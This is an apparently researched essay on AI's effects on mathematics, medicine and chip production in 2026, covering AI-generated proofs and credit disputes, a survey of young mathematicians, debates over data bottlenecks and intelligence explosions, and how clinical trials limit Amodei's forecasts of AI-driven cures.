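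Scientific American reported Buckmaster's allegation that OpenAI had taken on Navier–Stokes after learning that the pair were using a particular method on a related problem. OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen any of the pair's work before its release. It acknowledged that the pair were first on the forced Euler equations and noted that its own Euler result was for the unforced case. It thought it unlikely that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models, but could not rule this out.

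According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the quarrel raises the question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished work. It also affects how much we can conclude from the 88 hours. Even by OpenAI's account, people chose the problem, noticed which line of work looked promising and redirected the agents. The agents finished the problem quickly, but they could consult a saved copy of the internet, which included decades of human work on fluids.

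### A proof that nobody has read

On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, made with Claude. The generalised hypothesis implies the original, which dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the original hypothesis places all the function's non-trivial zeros on a single line, which gives the best possible limit on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value.

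Few people expected a proof so soon. In August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis was no closer to being solved than it had been a week earlier. In October, Tao guessed that people and AI would prove it together around 2050, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026). The same article reports that Alpöge and Claude took about six weeks.

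The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean and has no accompanying paper. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take 34 years to read at 20 pages a day. Yet the volunteers who maintain Lean's mathematical library confirmed the proof in a day. They had to check that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves that statement, and that it doesn't exploit a bug in Lean.

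Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three results from that day by how well people had "digested" them. A readable proof by Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu that the Euler equations can blow up without an outside force came first. A proof of the same for Navier–Stokes, with an incomplete write-up, came second, and the proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis came last.

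Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not correspond to its written proof. The theorem is true, because Lean checked it, but readers can't assume that the written proof correctly explains why.

### Questions, theories and explanations

Ord argued in August, in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, that even if proof were completely automated, the deepest parts of mathematics would remain to be done. Mathematicians once spent about half their working lives on numerical calculation, until computers took it over. Software such as Mathematica then took over much of the rearranging of formulas. Ord thinks proof will be automated next, and that choosing questions and opening new fields are more important than calculation, rearranging formulas or proof.

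Choosing questions is hard because there are so many. There are about 10¹³⁶ possible lines of 80 characters drawn from 50 symbols, far more than there are particles in the observable universe. Most are nonsense, but there are still far too many meaningful ones to try. Ord points out that a machine able to prove any true statement in a microsecond would not reach the unit distance problem before the stars burned out. A good mathematician somehow finds the important questions without looking at most of the others.

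Ord also measures a question's value in bits, where one bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer. If it takes 200 bits to state a theorem, the question of whether it is true already contains 199 of them, and the answer adds the last. This shows how much a good question narrows the search, but it is a poor measure of the work involved, since the last bit of Navier–Stokes took about 90 years.

Ord's examples of new fields are more persuasive. Nothing prevented the ancient Greeks from inventing probability theory, and someone could have explained the basic ideas of curved or four-dimensional space to Euclid in an afternoon, with figures drawn in the sand. Mathematicians took another two thousand years to think of them. Ord sees very little evidence that AI can make such leaps, though he allows that it may learn to do so quickly. One difficulty is that nobody has a good test for whether a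 question is worth asking, so developers have nothing to reward in training.

Patel replies that AI solved one of the Clay Institute's prize problems *without* those abilities. He is right that a machine can do astonishing work on questions that people have already asked. But this doesn't refute Ord, who never claimed that proof needed those abilities. The result suggests that the need for human insight will limit progress later than one might have expected, because mathematicians have already built up a large stock of good questions. OpenAI released hundreds more results in October, most of them from a single prompt. If machines answer these questions faster than people add new ones, the rate of progress will depend on how quickly good questions can be chosen.

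Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) doubts that this work will stay human either. It says that anyone who hopes AI is inherently unable to pose problems, write explanations or build theories is "bound to be disappointed". The Riemann proof may already contain new theory. One number theorist told Quanta Magazine that it draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, and others have discussed what its new ideas could make possible. Mathematicians can't judge how new those ideas are until they understand them.

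Explanation is currently the slowest step. Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, argues that anyone who proves a theorem has a duty to say which steps are new and which are well known. She criticises OpenAI for releasing 372 results in 719 files without properly crediting the ideas. Tao had worried in September that a mainly AI-generated solution to Navier–Stokes could spoil the problem as a source of further advances, since people learn a great deal from working on a hard problem. The Windows on Theory post is more hopeful. People can teach relativity to undergraduates because earlier scientists found the right abstractions, and the post predicts that AI will compress its own findings in the same way. If it does, explanation would speed up too, although each student would still need time to learn.

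### How it felt to young mathematicians

In October, three graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a survey of 268 early-career mathematicians at nearly 60 institutions. *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) reports that about 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen since mid-July, while 9% said it had risen. About 77% felt less motivated to do research, and 76% expected more difficulty getting a permanent post. If AI solved a problem they were working on, 86 respondents would be "very unhappy" and six "very happy".

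The respondents' reasons go beyond jobs. DeepTech reports that the motives they gave most often for choosing mathematics were deep understanding and creating or enjoying beauty, with solving problems third. Senior colleagues have suggested that people could specialise in making sense of AI proofs, but more than half of the respondents would rather leave the field if that were the only work left. One compared an AI proof to a bridge between two mountain peaks, saying that travellers can cross it safely but won't know why it had to stand there unless they have climbed through the valley.

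Trust has suffered as well. One respondent's research group showed a visitor a problem they had been working on for months, and they all agreed to work on it together without AI. A few days later, the visitor emailed them a complete AI-generated proof. Some respondents now avoid discussing unfinished work or listing ideas for future research in their papers. This secrecy could slow the mathematical work that still depends on people.

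The survey probably isn't representative. It began as a small questionnaire for one department and spread from there, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. It also asked how the odds of staying had changed and didn't count people who left. Other sources are more positive. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* draws on August interviews with more than 20 mathematicians, many of whom were optimistic about their own work. Avigad (2026), in *The Future of Mathematics*, found the tone on mathematical blogs generally positive. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, called AI "a fantastic tool" for him "at this stage in my career".

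That last phrase may explain much of the difference. An established professor gets a powerful assistant, while a student may lose the career the tool was supposed to help with. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) want departments to judge people less by their papers and more by their understanding, through talks, discussion and oral examinations. This might protect what the students value, but departments would have to change their hiring rules much faster than usual. The survey is a reason for caution about utopia, because it suggests that people can lose something they live for even when their field is making its fastest progress ever.

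### Whether AI research will go the same way

Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and perhaps within months, mainly because of its progress in mathematics. He accepts that today's systems do best at well-defined problems, but thinks this will matter less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, whereas AI companies mostly want a method that works, even if nobody can explain it. So AI companies would gain more from trying thousands of unglamorous ideas than mathematicians do from settling thousands of obscure conjectures.

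He gives the example of the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Many researchers had seen the value of attention, its central mechanism, before the transformer was published in 2017. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks somebody could have invented it two years earlier by combining the available pieces. That would have taken persistence and a wide knowledge of neighbouring fields, strengths that AI has shown in mathematics.

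AI research resembles mathematics more in finding ideas than in testing them. Lean can check a proof conclusively within hours or days. Testing a new training method requires scarce compute and long training runs, so an AI company could have 10,000 agents propose methods within a week and then need months to find out which methods work.

### Skills that need practice

Even if AI research progressed as mathematics has, other fields might not. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI gets good at what it can practise, and that most important work offers little to practise on. Programmers have produced enormous amounts of code, which is the work itself, but the written record of most other tasks contains only descriptions and advice. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He says Claude can write convincing strategy advice for the board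 game Dominion without being much good at playing it.

The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. An AI improving itself inside a data centre would have to judge its progress by tests. It might keep improving at a test of political skill without becoming any better at winning elections. Reed doesn't think simulations would solve this. Whether a new product succeeds depends on the choices of millions of customers, and that information doesn't exist until somebody offers them the product. He concludes that superintelligence across all fields will come only through slow and expensive use of AI in the real economy.

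Tom Davidson replies in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) that AI would need to invent a way of learning that gets as much from each example as a person does, rather than master every job inside the data centre. The learning method behind AlphaZero mastered both chess and Go, even though a program trained on chess can't play Go. Similarly, the human brain evolved for hunting and gathering but can learn string theory.

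Davidson accepts that data problems would slow an explosion in two ways. Developers now improve their training data largely by drawing on human experts, and once AI surpasses those experts, it will have to produce better examples itself. AI also understands today's methods partly because people have written millions of pages about them. When AI invents a new method, no such body of writing will exist, so it may be worse at using its own methods than ours. Davidson calls this a "paradigm tax". He would be surprised if these problems made the explosion take more than twice as long.

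Davidson argues that poor data would not stop an intelligence explosion. Suppose three successive generations of AI would have taken 12, 9 and 6.75 months. If poor data makes each one take 50% longer, they take 18, 13.5 and about 10 months, and progress still accelerates. But this assumes that the handicap stays the same. If it multiplied by 1.5 with every generation, the times would be 18, about 20 and about 23 months, and progress would slow down. Davidson gives reasons to expect a steady handicap, but nobody has yet observed AI learning from data well above the human level across a whole field.

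He also mentions a more serious threat, which is that some new methods help only in larger training runs. He counts this as a shortage of compute. If software would have improved half as fast without growth in training compute, Ho and Whitfill's estimate of r for language models would also halve, to about 0.95, which is just too low for progress to accelerate.

Davidson thinks AI could pick up most jobs quickly once it learns as efficiently as people. If 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI would have more than 300 years of experience to learn from in each one. He guesses that in competitive industries it could automate most work within a year of the intelligence explosion. He admits that firms may refuse to share their data, since AI companies now win business customers by promising never to train on it.

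Reed thinks a takeoff would not be so quick even if firms cooperated. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, he imagines every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wearing a camera and explaining their work. The first months of recordings would probably fail to teach the AI what it needed, and researchers would then have to learn how to use this new kind of data. Such delays could add several years to a takeoff.

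The successes in mathematics don't settle this argument, because mathematics is where Reed would expect AI to do best. Davidson suggests a more useful test. Developers could create a learning method using only mathematics and programming, then see how quickly it picks up unfamiliar work such as specialised accounting software or an old government computer system. If it learned these as fast as a new employee, Reed's case would be much weaker. Physical work would be a harder test. AlphaZero mastered chess after four hours of playing against itself, but self-driving cars have taken decades, partly because developers must keep each round of learning safe on real roads. Even an AI that learned perfectly might need 60 years to find out which medicines slow ageing, and both sides mostly accept that kind of delay.

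## Medicine: Amodei's forecast and the time that trials take

Curing disease is the benefit people most often hope for from an intelligence explosion, but it depends on experiments that take time. The only way to learn whether a drug works in people is to give it to some of them and wait. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who used to work in biology, expects AI to fit most of a century of medical progress into a decade, even after explicitly allowing for slow experiments.

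### A country of geniuses in a data centre

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei defines "powerful AI", which he sums up as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Such an AI would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, could do anything a person can do through a computer, and could work alone on a task for days or weeks. It would have no body, but it could control laboratory equipment or tell people which experiments to run. The computers that trained it could run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed.

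He rejected the extreme view that such a country would transform the world within days, because it takes time to build hardware and run experiments. He also rejected the opposite extreme, that data and social obstacles already limit progress so tightly that more intelligence would add little. Amodei could think of hundreds of problems that a large group of very clever people would solve much faster.

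To find a position between them, he borrowed an idea from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and once it has run out of planes, hiring more pilots doesn't help much. Amodei proposed asking the same question about intelligence: how much does being smarter help with a given task, and what runs short when intelligence is plentiful? He listed five things that limit these "marginal returns to intelligence":

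- Cells, animals and machines work at their own speed, and many experiments have to follow one another because each builds on the last.
- Some questions lack data. Amodei's example, like Kelly's, is particle physics, where progress waits on accelerators.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a huge increase in computing power would extend predictions only slightly.
- Laws, habits and the need to avoid harming people rule out many shortcuts.
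- Physical laws set absolute limits.

Amodei expects all but the last of these to loosen over time. A clever enough researcher might learn from cells in a dish what used to require live animals, or design trials that need fewer patients. He applies the same reasoning to AI that improves itself. He thinks this will probably happen but matter less than people imagine, because other shortages will come to limit science outside AI.

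### Why ten times and not a hundred

Amodei's forecast for biology depends on his view that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of progress in the field. His examples include gene sequencing, mRNA vaccines and CRISPR, a method of editing genes. He thinks powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

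He gives several reasons. The same few scientists often make more than one of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many discoveries could have come sooner. Biologists knew about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it for general gene editing. Successful projects have often been small ones that nobody expected much from. Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue many at once.

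A tenfold increase gives Amodei's main forecast of 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He is open to a thousand years' progress in the same period, but very sceptical of a hundred years' progress in one year. Experiments take time, and even if researchers run many in parallel, they have to repeat the cycle of trying and learning at least a few times.

The argument about timing is the strongest part of this, since slow experiments can't explain why an idea sat unused for 25 years. But the examples are all successes. Nobody has counted the equally clever ideas that failed because the biology turned out differently, and those failures would show how much depends on experiments.

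Amodei expected that in a "compressed 21st century" doctors would be able to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, prevent Alzheimer's and most genetic disease, and cure most mental illness. He thought the human lifespan might double to 150 years. He also thought cancer deaths and new cases could fall by 95% or more, and pointed out that death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. At that rate, deaths would fall by 87% in a century, and a 95% cut would take nearly 150 years.

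### What Amodei has changed since 2024

The essay's forecast period starts when powerful AI arrives, which Amodei thought could happen as early as 2026. His estimate was still close to that early in 2026, when he told Patel in the interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that he saw a 90% chance of a country of geniuses within ten years and had a hunch, at about even odds, that it would take one to three.

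Amodei had become more worried about what happens after a discovery. In 2024 he had written that medicine has an unusually good record of getting its inventions used. In the interview he said that somebody must also manufacture each new drug, get it approved and deliver it, and that the world has had a polio vaccine for 50 years without eradicating the disease. He also expected AI to find drugs faster than the approval process could handle them. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he described the earlier essay as the dream of a civilisation that had already dealt with the risks of AI.

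His public statements have become bolder. In September he predicted that AI could help cure most diseases within five to ten years, after Claude had found a molecular machine that may be a new way to edit genes (Mion, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*). In November, in a video for investors considering Anthropic's shares, he said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". Germany's former health minister Karl Lauterbach called this impossible for cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness, and several doctors also objected (Constantin, 2026, *Can AI cure cancer?*). Drug company executives have similar doubts, saying that AI can't bypass trials and approvals (Shrivastav, *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?*).

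The forecast date has hardly changed, since a decade from powerful AI in 2026 or 2027 ends at about the same time as a decade from November 2026. But the forecast no longer includes the qualifications Amodei made in 2024, when he expected some rare cancers to persist and thought doctors might never be able to reverse much of the damage in people who already had Alzheimer's. Anthropic's founders were more careful in their letter to the same investors, writing that AI would "potentially" cure these diseases.

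### From a target to an approved drug

A new drug usually begins with a target, most often a protein that plays some part in the disease. Chemists then look for a molecule that acts on the target and is stable, safe and practical to make. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*, a 2026 review, puts the usual time from target to candidate at three to five years. Tests on animals follow, and then three phases of trials in people. The American trade association BIO and its partners tracked thousands of drug programmes through these phases between 2011 and 2020, with the following averages:

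| Stage | Purpose | Time | Share that go on to the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | Safety and dose, usually in a few dozen healthy people | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase II | First evidence that the drug works, usually in a few hundred patients at most | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase III | Proof of benefit, often in thousands of patients | 3.3 years | 58% |
| Review | Regulators examine the results | 1.3 years | 91% |

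Of 100 drugs that enter Phase I, 52 reach Phase II, 15 reach Phase III and about 8 reach patients. Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), gives a slightly higher success rate of about 10%. OpenAI puts the average length of clinical trials at nearly 7.5 years, less than the roughly nine years in the table. Such averages depend on which drugs researchers include and how they count the gaps between phases.

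OpenAI also notes that the cost of developing a drug roughly doubles every nine years, which amounts to an almost fiftyfold rise in half a century. This cost kept rising even as the price of reading a genome fell by several orders of magnitude. Cheap sequencing has taught biologists a great deal, but so far it has not made drugs any cheaper to develop, which counts against the view that better tools lead quickly to better medicine.

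Amdahl's law limits how much AI could speed up drug development by accelerating discovery alone. For example, a drug might spend four years in discovery and six in trials and review. If AI made discovery instant, the drug would arrive after six years instead of ten, only 1.67 times as fast. Even with instant discovery, a tenfold speedup would require trials and review to take a single year. With the longer averages in the table, instant discovery would make the process only about 1.4 times as fast.

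### Rentosertib

The best-documented drug that AI helped to design is Insilico Medicine's rentosertib. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease of unknown cause that scars the lungs and often kills within a few years. One AI system identified a protein called TNIK as a likely target, and others generated molecules to block it. According to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, the paper that describes the discovery, the work took about 18 months from target to drug candidate. This usually takes roughly three to five years. The drug then went through a Phase I trial in 78 healthy people.

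The next trial, a small early version of Phase II known as phase 2a, involved 71 patients in China. According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, researchers randomly assigned the patients to take 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day, 60 mg once a day, or a placebo for up to 12 weeks. All the patients continued with their usual medicines.

The trial mainly tested safety, and most patients tolerated the drug, although a few had liver problems or diarrhoea. It attracted attention for its results on forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that capacity rose by an average of 98.4 ml in the group taking 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 ml in the placebo group. A change of about 80 ml is large enough for patients to notice.

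This is promising, but each group had only about 18 people. The results, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, had widely overlapping 95% confidence intervals of 11 to 186 ml for the 60 mg group and −116 to 76 ml for the placebo group. Bexotegrast, a lung fibrosis drug designed by people, also showed promise in a 12-week trial, where it slowed the loss of lung capacity, but its developer stopped a larger trial in 2025 because of safety concerns.

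Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) announced the Phase III trial in July 2026, and in September Insilico Medicine (2026) said it had given the drug to the first patient. The company calls this the first Phase III trial of a drug that came from generative AI. It chose the molecule early in 2021, so reaching Phase III took about another five and a half years, more than three times as long as the discovery. If Phase III and review take the average time, patients could have the drug in 2031. AI would then have made the whole process about 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast as usual.

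The tools that found rentosertib date from 2019 to 2021 and were far weaker than today's models, so the case provides little evidence of how good AI is now at choosing drugs. It does show how much a faster start helps when the trials take as long as usual. People sometimes credit AI with even older work. Transformer describes a cancer vaccine that people on social media cited as an AI discovery, although it had entered Phase I in September 2022, after years of laboratory research and before the release of ChatGPT.

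### Laboratories that a model runs

Amodei imagines AI as a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, has robots or people carry them out, and invents new methods of measurement. Critics have often said that AI can analyse biologists' data but can't produce better data, and he replies that they picture the wrong kind of AI.

In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported an experiment close to this description. They connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's automated laboratory and asked it to make protein more cheaply using cell-free synthesis, which uses the contents of broken-open cells instead of living cells. GPT-5 chose the mixtures, robots prepared and measured them, and the results went back to GPT-5 for the next round. After six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures, it had cut the cost of the protein to 40% below the best earlier result.

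People still chose the goal, handled the chemicals and improved the laboratory's procedures. They tested only one protein, which glows and is therefore easy to measure. The task suited automation because researchers can soon measure how much protein a mixture makes, and a robot can test hundreds of mixtures side by side. An experiment on tumours in mice would take months per round, however well a model designed it.

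Biologists spend much of their time on other work that AI can speed up. Fortune (2026) reports that the Allen Institute and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, two large American research organisations, use agents built on Claude to analyse and label data and to coordinate projects, tasks that can stretch research over years. Anthropic's founders say that its models can cut the time needed to write up a clinical trial "from months to minutes". These savings in thinking and writing are useful, but they do not shorten the time a patient spends on a drug.

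### Drugs that fail less often

Amodei's main answer to the problem of trials is that they are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge studies to tell whether it does more good than harm. Drugs with large effects need smaller trials, and regulators approve them faster.

The statistics support him. Suppose a trial compares a drug with a placebo in two equal groups, and h is the fraction of the original risk that remains with the drug. To have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit, by the usual standard of proof, researchers must wait until the number of patients who have suffered the event in question, such as a fracture or a death, reaches roughly

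events needed = 31 / (ln h)²

For example, if 1% of untreated patients with a bone disease have a fracture each year, a trial would have to record about 250 fractures to show that a drug prevents 30% of them. That means following some 10,000 people for three years. For a drug that prevents 90% of fractures, fewer than ten would be enough, so the trial would need only several hundred people.

Teslo, a geneticist who campaigns for more clinical trials, replies that Amodei confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. She argues that a better drug doesn't by itself speed up recruitment, satisfy a regulator or make a disease progress more quickly. She attributes to Amodei a forecast that trials will take one year. Patel suggested that figure in the interview, but Amodei's essay also mentions a delay of about one year from start to finish.

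Her example is osteoporosis, which weakens the bones of many older women. Researchers have an unusually good animal model for it, a rat with its ovaries removed, and 83.7% of Phase III trials for the disease succeed, compared with 57.8% for drugs in general. Even with that success rate, only two osteoporosis drugs are in late-stage development. Fractures are rare, so a Phase III trial has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years to record enough of them, which costs $500 million to $1 billion.

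The osteoporosis example shows that predictable success is not enough, but it doesn't refute Amodei, who was talking about drugs with much larger effects. On the calculation above, a drug that prevented nearly all fractures would avoid most of this cost. Such drugs are hard to find, however. Teslo points out that AI systems learn mainly from data on cells and animals, which are imperfect models of people. To predict reliably what will work in people, they need data from people, which come from trials.

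Side effects set another minimum on the size and length of trials. If none of n patients suffers a particular harm, researchers can be 95% confident only that it affects fewer than about 3 in n. A trial of 600 people can therefore miss a harm that affects one person in 300. To rule out a harm that affects one in 10,000, researchers need about 30,000 people, however well the drug works. Detecting a harm that takes ten years to appear requires following patients for that long.

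### Many trials at once

A six-year delay for each drug would matter less if researchers tested many more drugs. Suppose AI makes discovery instant and ten times as many successful drugs go through trials as now. Approvals would continue at today's rate until the first of the new drugs is approved, then rise to ten times that rate. The table shows how many years' worth of approvals, at today's rate, would occur in the first ten years.

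| Length of trials and review | Speed-up for a single drug | Approvals in the first ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 1.67 times | 46 years' worth |
| 3 years | 3.3 times | 73 years' worth |
| 1 year | 10 times | 91 years' worth |

Even if trials take as long as they do now, the total comes close to the bottom of Amodei's range. This is the best defence of his forecast. Amdahl's law limits how soon any one drug can arrive, but many drugs can still arrive at the same time.

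The factor of ten is the weak point. If AI didn't improve the success rate, ten times as many approvals would require ten times as many trials, with ten times as many patients, doctors and hospital beds. Teslo notes that recruiting even 1,000 patients at ten hospitals takes time. AI can match patients to trials and choose better sites, but for a rare disease there may not be enough patients in the world for ten trials at once. A higher success rate would ease the shortage. If half of the drugs that entered trials succeeded, instead of about one in ten, the same number of trials would produce five times as many drugs. With six-year trials, that would bring 26 years' worth of approvals in the first decade.

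When trials run in parallel, researchers also can't use the results of one to design another. Amodei accepts that new treatments will need "a few tries" in people. If each try takes one year, researchers can make several in a decade, but if each takes six, they won't finish the second within the decade. A hundred teams could test a hundred theories of Alzheimer's at the same time, but if the right theory depended on a surprising result from one of those trials, nobody could test it until that trial was over.

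### Early markers for slow diseases

Researchers can sometimes shorten a trial by measuring something that changes sooner. A surrogate endpoint is a biological marker that reliably predicts the outcome patients care about, as bone density predicts fractures. Teslo cites a 2015 study that links surrogate endpoints to investment in cancer research. American regulators accepted quick surrogates in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers, compared with about half for solid tumours, and blood cancers attracted 112% more private research money. The study estimated that bringing a treatment to market one year sooner raises investment by 7 to 23%.

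AI could search old trials for new markers, but regulators would also have to accept them. Getting bone density accepted as a marker in osteoporosis trials took 12 years. Teslo blames scattered data, an opaque approval process and poor incentives, since a company that pays to establish a marker helps its competitors as much as itself. More intelligence would help only a little with these problems.

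Regulators also have good reason to be cautious. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, a known warning sign of sudden death. The drugs improved the heartbeat, but when researchers finally ran a large trial, patients given either of two such drugs died more often than those given a placebo. A marker that predicts an outcome well in untreated patients can still mislead doctors about what a drug does.

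This problem is greatest for ageing, where Amodei thinks the most important need may be a reliable marker that a drug can't improve without slowing ageing itself. Several "ageing clocks" estimate a person's biological age from blood and other measurements. Insilico Medicine's *《自然•生物技术》：英矽智能AI创新药Rentosertib展现抗衰潜力* reports that rentosertib lowered patients' estimated biological age on six such clocks. The drug may slow ageing, or it may only make sick people less sick. To find out, researchers would have to see whether people whose estimated biological age falls live longer.

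Such a trial could be shorter than a lifetime. About 2% of 70-year-olds die each year, and by the formula above, researchers could detect the effect of a drug that cut this rate by a tenth if they followed 30,000 people of that age for five years. But that would show only that the drug helps people who are already old. A treatment that people must start at 40 would take decades to test. Amodei concedes in a footnote that scientists might double the human lifespan within the ten years of his forecast without knowing it.

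Preventing Alzheimer's involves a similar but shorter delay. In one trial, researchers gave the drug solanezumab or a placebo to 1,169 older people who had signs of the disease in their brains but no symptoms. They followed each person for about four and a half years and found no benefit. The trial took nine years from first enrolment to result. A company that began a similar trial today would get its answer in about 2035, at the end of the decade in which Amodei expects the disease to become a relic.

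### What the Covid-19 vaccines needed

Covid-19 vaccines are usually cited as proof that development and approval can go much faster. Amodei notes that the mRNA vaccines won approval, strictly speaking for emergency use, in nine months, and thinks it should have taken about two. They avoided most of the usual delays between stages because governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, companies overlapped phases that normally follow one another, and regulators examined data as they came in.

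Other conditions were specific to the pandemic. Scientists had worked on mRNA and related coronaviruses for years, so they knew what to target. Volunteers were plentiful, and Pfizer enrolled about 44,000 in a few months. The disease was also spreading so fast that 170 participants had caught it by November 2020, 162 of them in the placebo group. Researchers testing a bone drug can't count on a similar surge in fractures. Vaccines are also quick to test because their benefit appears within weeks.

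Approval in two months would have meant giving up some of the safety evidence. American regulators wanted at least half of the participants to be observed for two months after their last dose. Even the full trials were too small to reveal every harm. Doctors recognised that the mRNA vaccines occasionally cause heart inflammation, mostly in young men, only after millions of people had received them. The vaccines were still well worth using, and delay in a pandemic leads to many deaths. Regulators would have more reason to wait before approving a drug that healthy people would take for decades to slow ageing.

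The economist Tyler Cowen, in his response to Amodei, *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (Marginal Revolution, 2024), gave more weight than Amodei to human failings and to existing laws and institutions. The pandemic supports both views, because institutions moved quickly when every government wanted the same thing at once, but most went back to their old pace after the emergency.

Some reforms wouldn't need an emergency. In Australia an ethics committee can approve most early trials, and researchers then only have to notify the national regulator. In the United States they must also apply to the Food and Drug Administration. People in the industry told Teslo that Australian sites start giving patients drugs about twice as fast. Amodei also wants simpler approval for drugs whose benefits are large and obvious. Such changes would help most with cancers and infections, where a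 treatment shows its effect within months. They would help less with Alzheimer's and ageing, where trials take long mainly because the conditions progress slowly.

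## Chips, power and robots: the pace of building things

Factories and power plants take years to build, just as drug trials take years to run, but much of the construction delay comes from a shortage of machines and workers. Machines can make more machines, so this delay might shrink as production grows. Both halves of the optimistic argument depend on faster building, because AI will need more chips once better software stops helping, and people need homes, energy and equipment as well as ideas.

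### Three feedback loops

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill, describes three feedback loops through which AI could help produce better AI. In the software loop, AI improves training methods and data, which requires no new chips. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over research and design at companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds the machines that print them. In the chip production loop, AI and robots do all the work of making more chips, from mining the raw materials to building and running the factories.

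| Loop | What must happen before AI benefits | Delay | Chance that the loop accelerates by itself | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Developers train a new model | About 3 months | 50% | About a trillion times |
| Chip technology | Fabs adopt the new design and print a stock of chips | Many months | 65% | About a million times |
| Chip production | Builders complete new fabs | Years | 80% | About 100,000 times on Earth |

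Forethought expects the software loop to start first, followed by chip design and then chip production. Software work is entirely virtual, and AI companies can easily collect data on how their own staff do it. Chip design also happens largely on computers, but its tasks are more varied, experts pass much of their knowledge from master to apprentice, and engineers have to test their ideas in physical experiments. Chip production requires physical skills of every kind, and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI.

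The loops with the longest delays are also the most likely to keep accelerating once machines do all the work. Setting aside regulation and war, Forethought puts the chance of continued acceleration at 75% for software and chip technology together and 90% for all three loops. For the third loop, it argues that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so output more than doubles if they also improve the design even slightly.

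The evidence on chip technology looks surprisingly favorable. Each doubling of hardware research has brought about five doublings in the number of calculations a dollar buys. This record is compatible with the 18-fold fall in research productivity that Thorstad cites as a warning. Research effort rose 18-fold from 1971 to 2014, which is only about four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. Ideas became much harder to find, but the returns to research effort stayed near 5, far above the threshold of 1.

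Forethought expects a lower figure in an intelligence explosion, because AI would multiply only the thinking that goes into chip research, and because returns should fall as chips approach physical limits. The historical gains also came while companies kept building new and more expensive fabs, so those gains were partly due to the slowest loop.

### How far each loop could go

Forethought estimates how much AI software could improve by comparing it with the brain. It supposes that training the first AI as good as top human experts will take about 10²⁹ calculations, and that a person's learning takes about 10²⁴. Matching the brain's efficiency would then cut the computing needed by a factor of 100,000. Forethought guesses, with very wide uncertainty, that software could improve by another factor of 10 million.

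Chips could probably become 100 times better with present kinds of technology, and about a million times better if engineers approached Landauer's limit, the least energy that a computer must spend to erase one bit of information. The limit is

E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this comes to about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A computer that never erased anything could in principle use even less.

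Chip production could grow 100,000-fold using energy captured on Earth, and by a further factor of a billion if collectors in space captured all of the Sun's energy. Forethought converts gains like these into jumps in AI ability as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If AI keeps improving with compute as it has so far, better software could bring about four more such jumps, better chip technology two, and greater chip production between two and five.

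These ceilings are too distant to prevent an explosion, but approaching them could take a long time. A 100,000-fold increase in chip production is about 17 doublings, which would take 17 years at one doubling a year, or about 50 years at one every three years.

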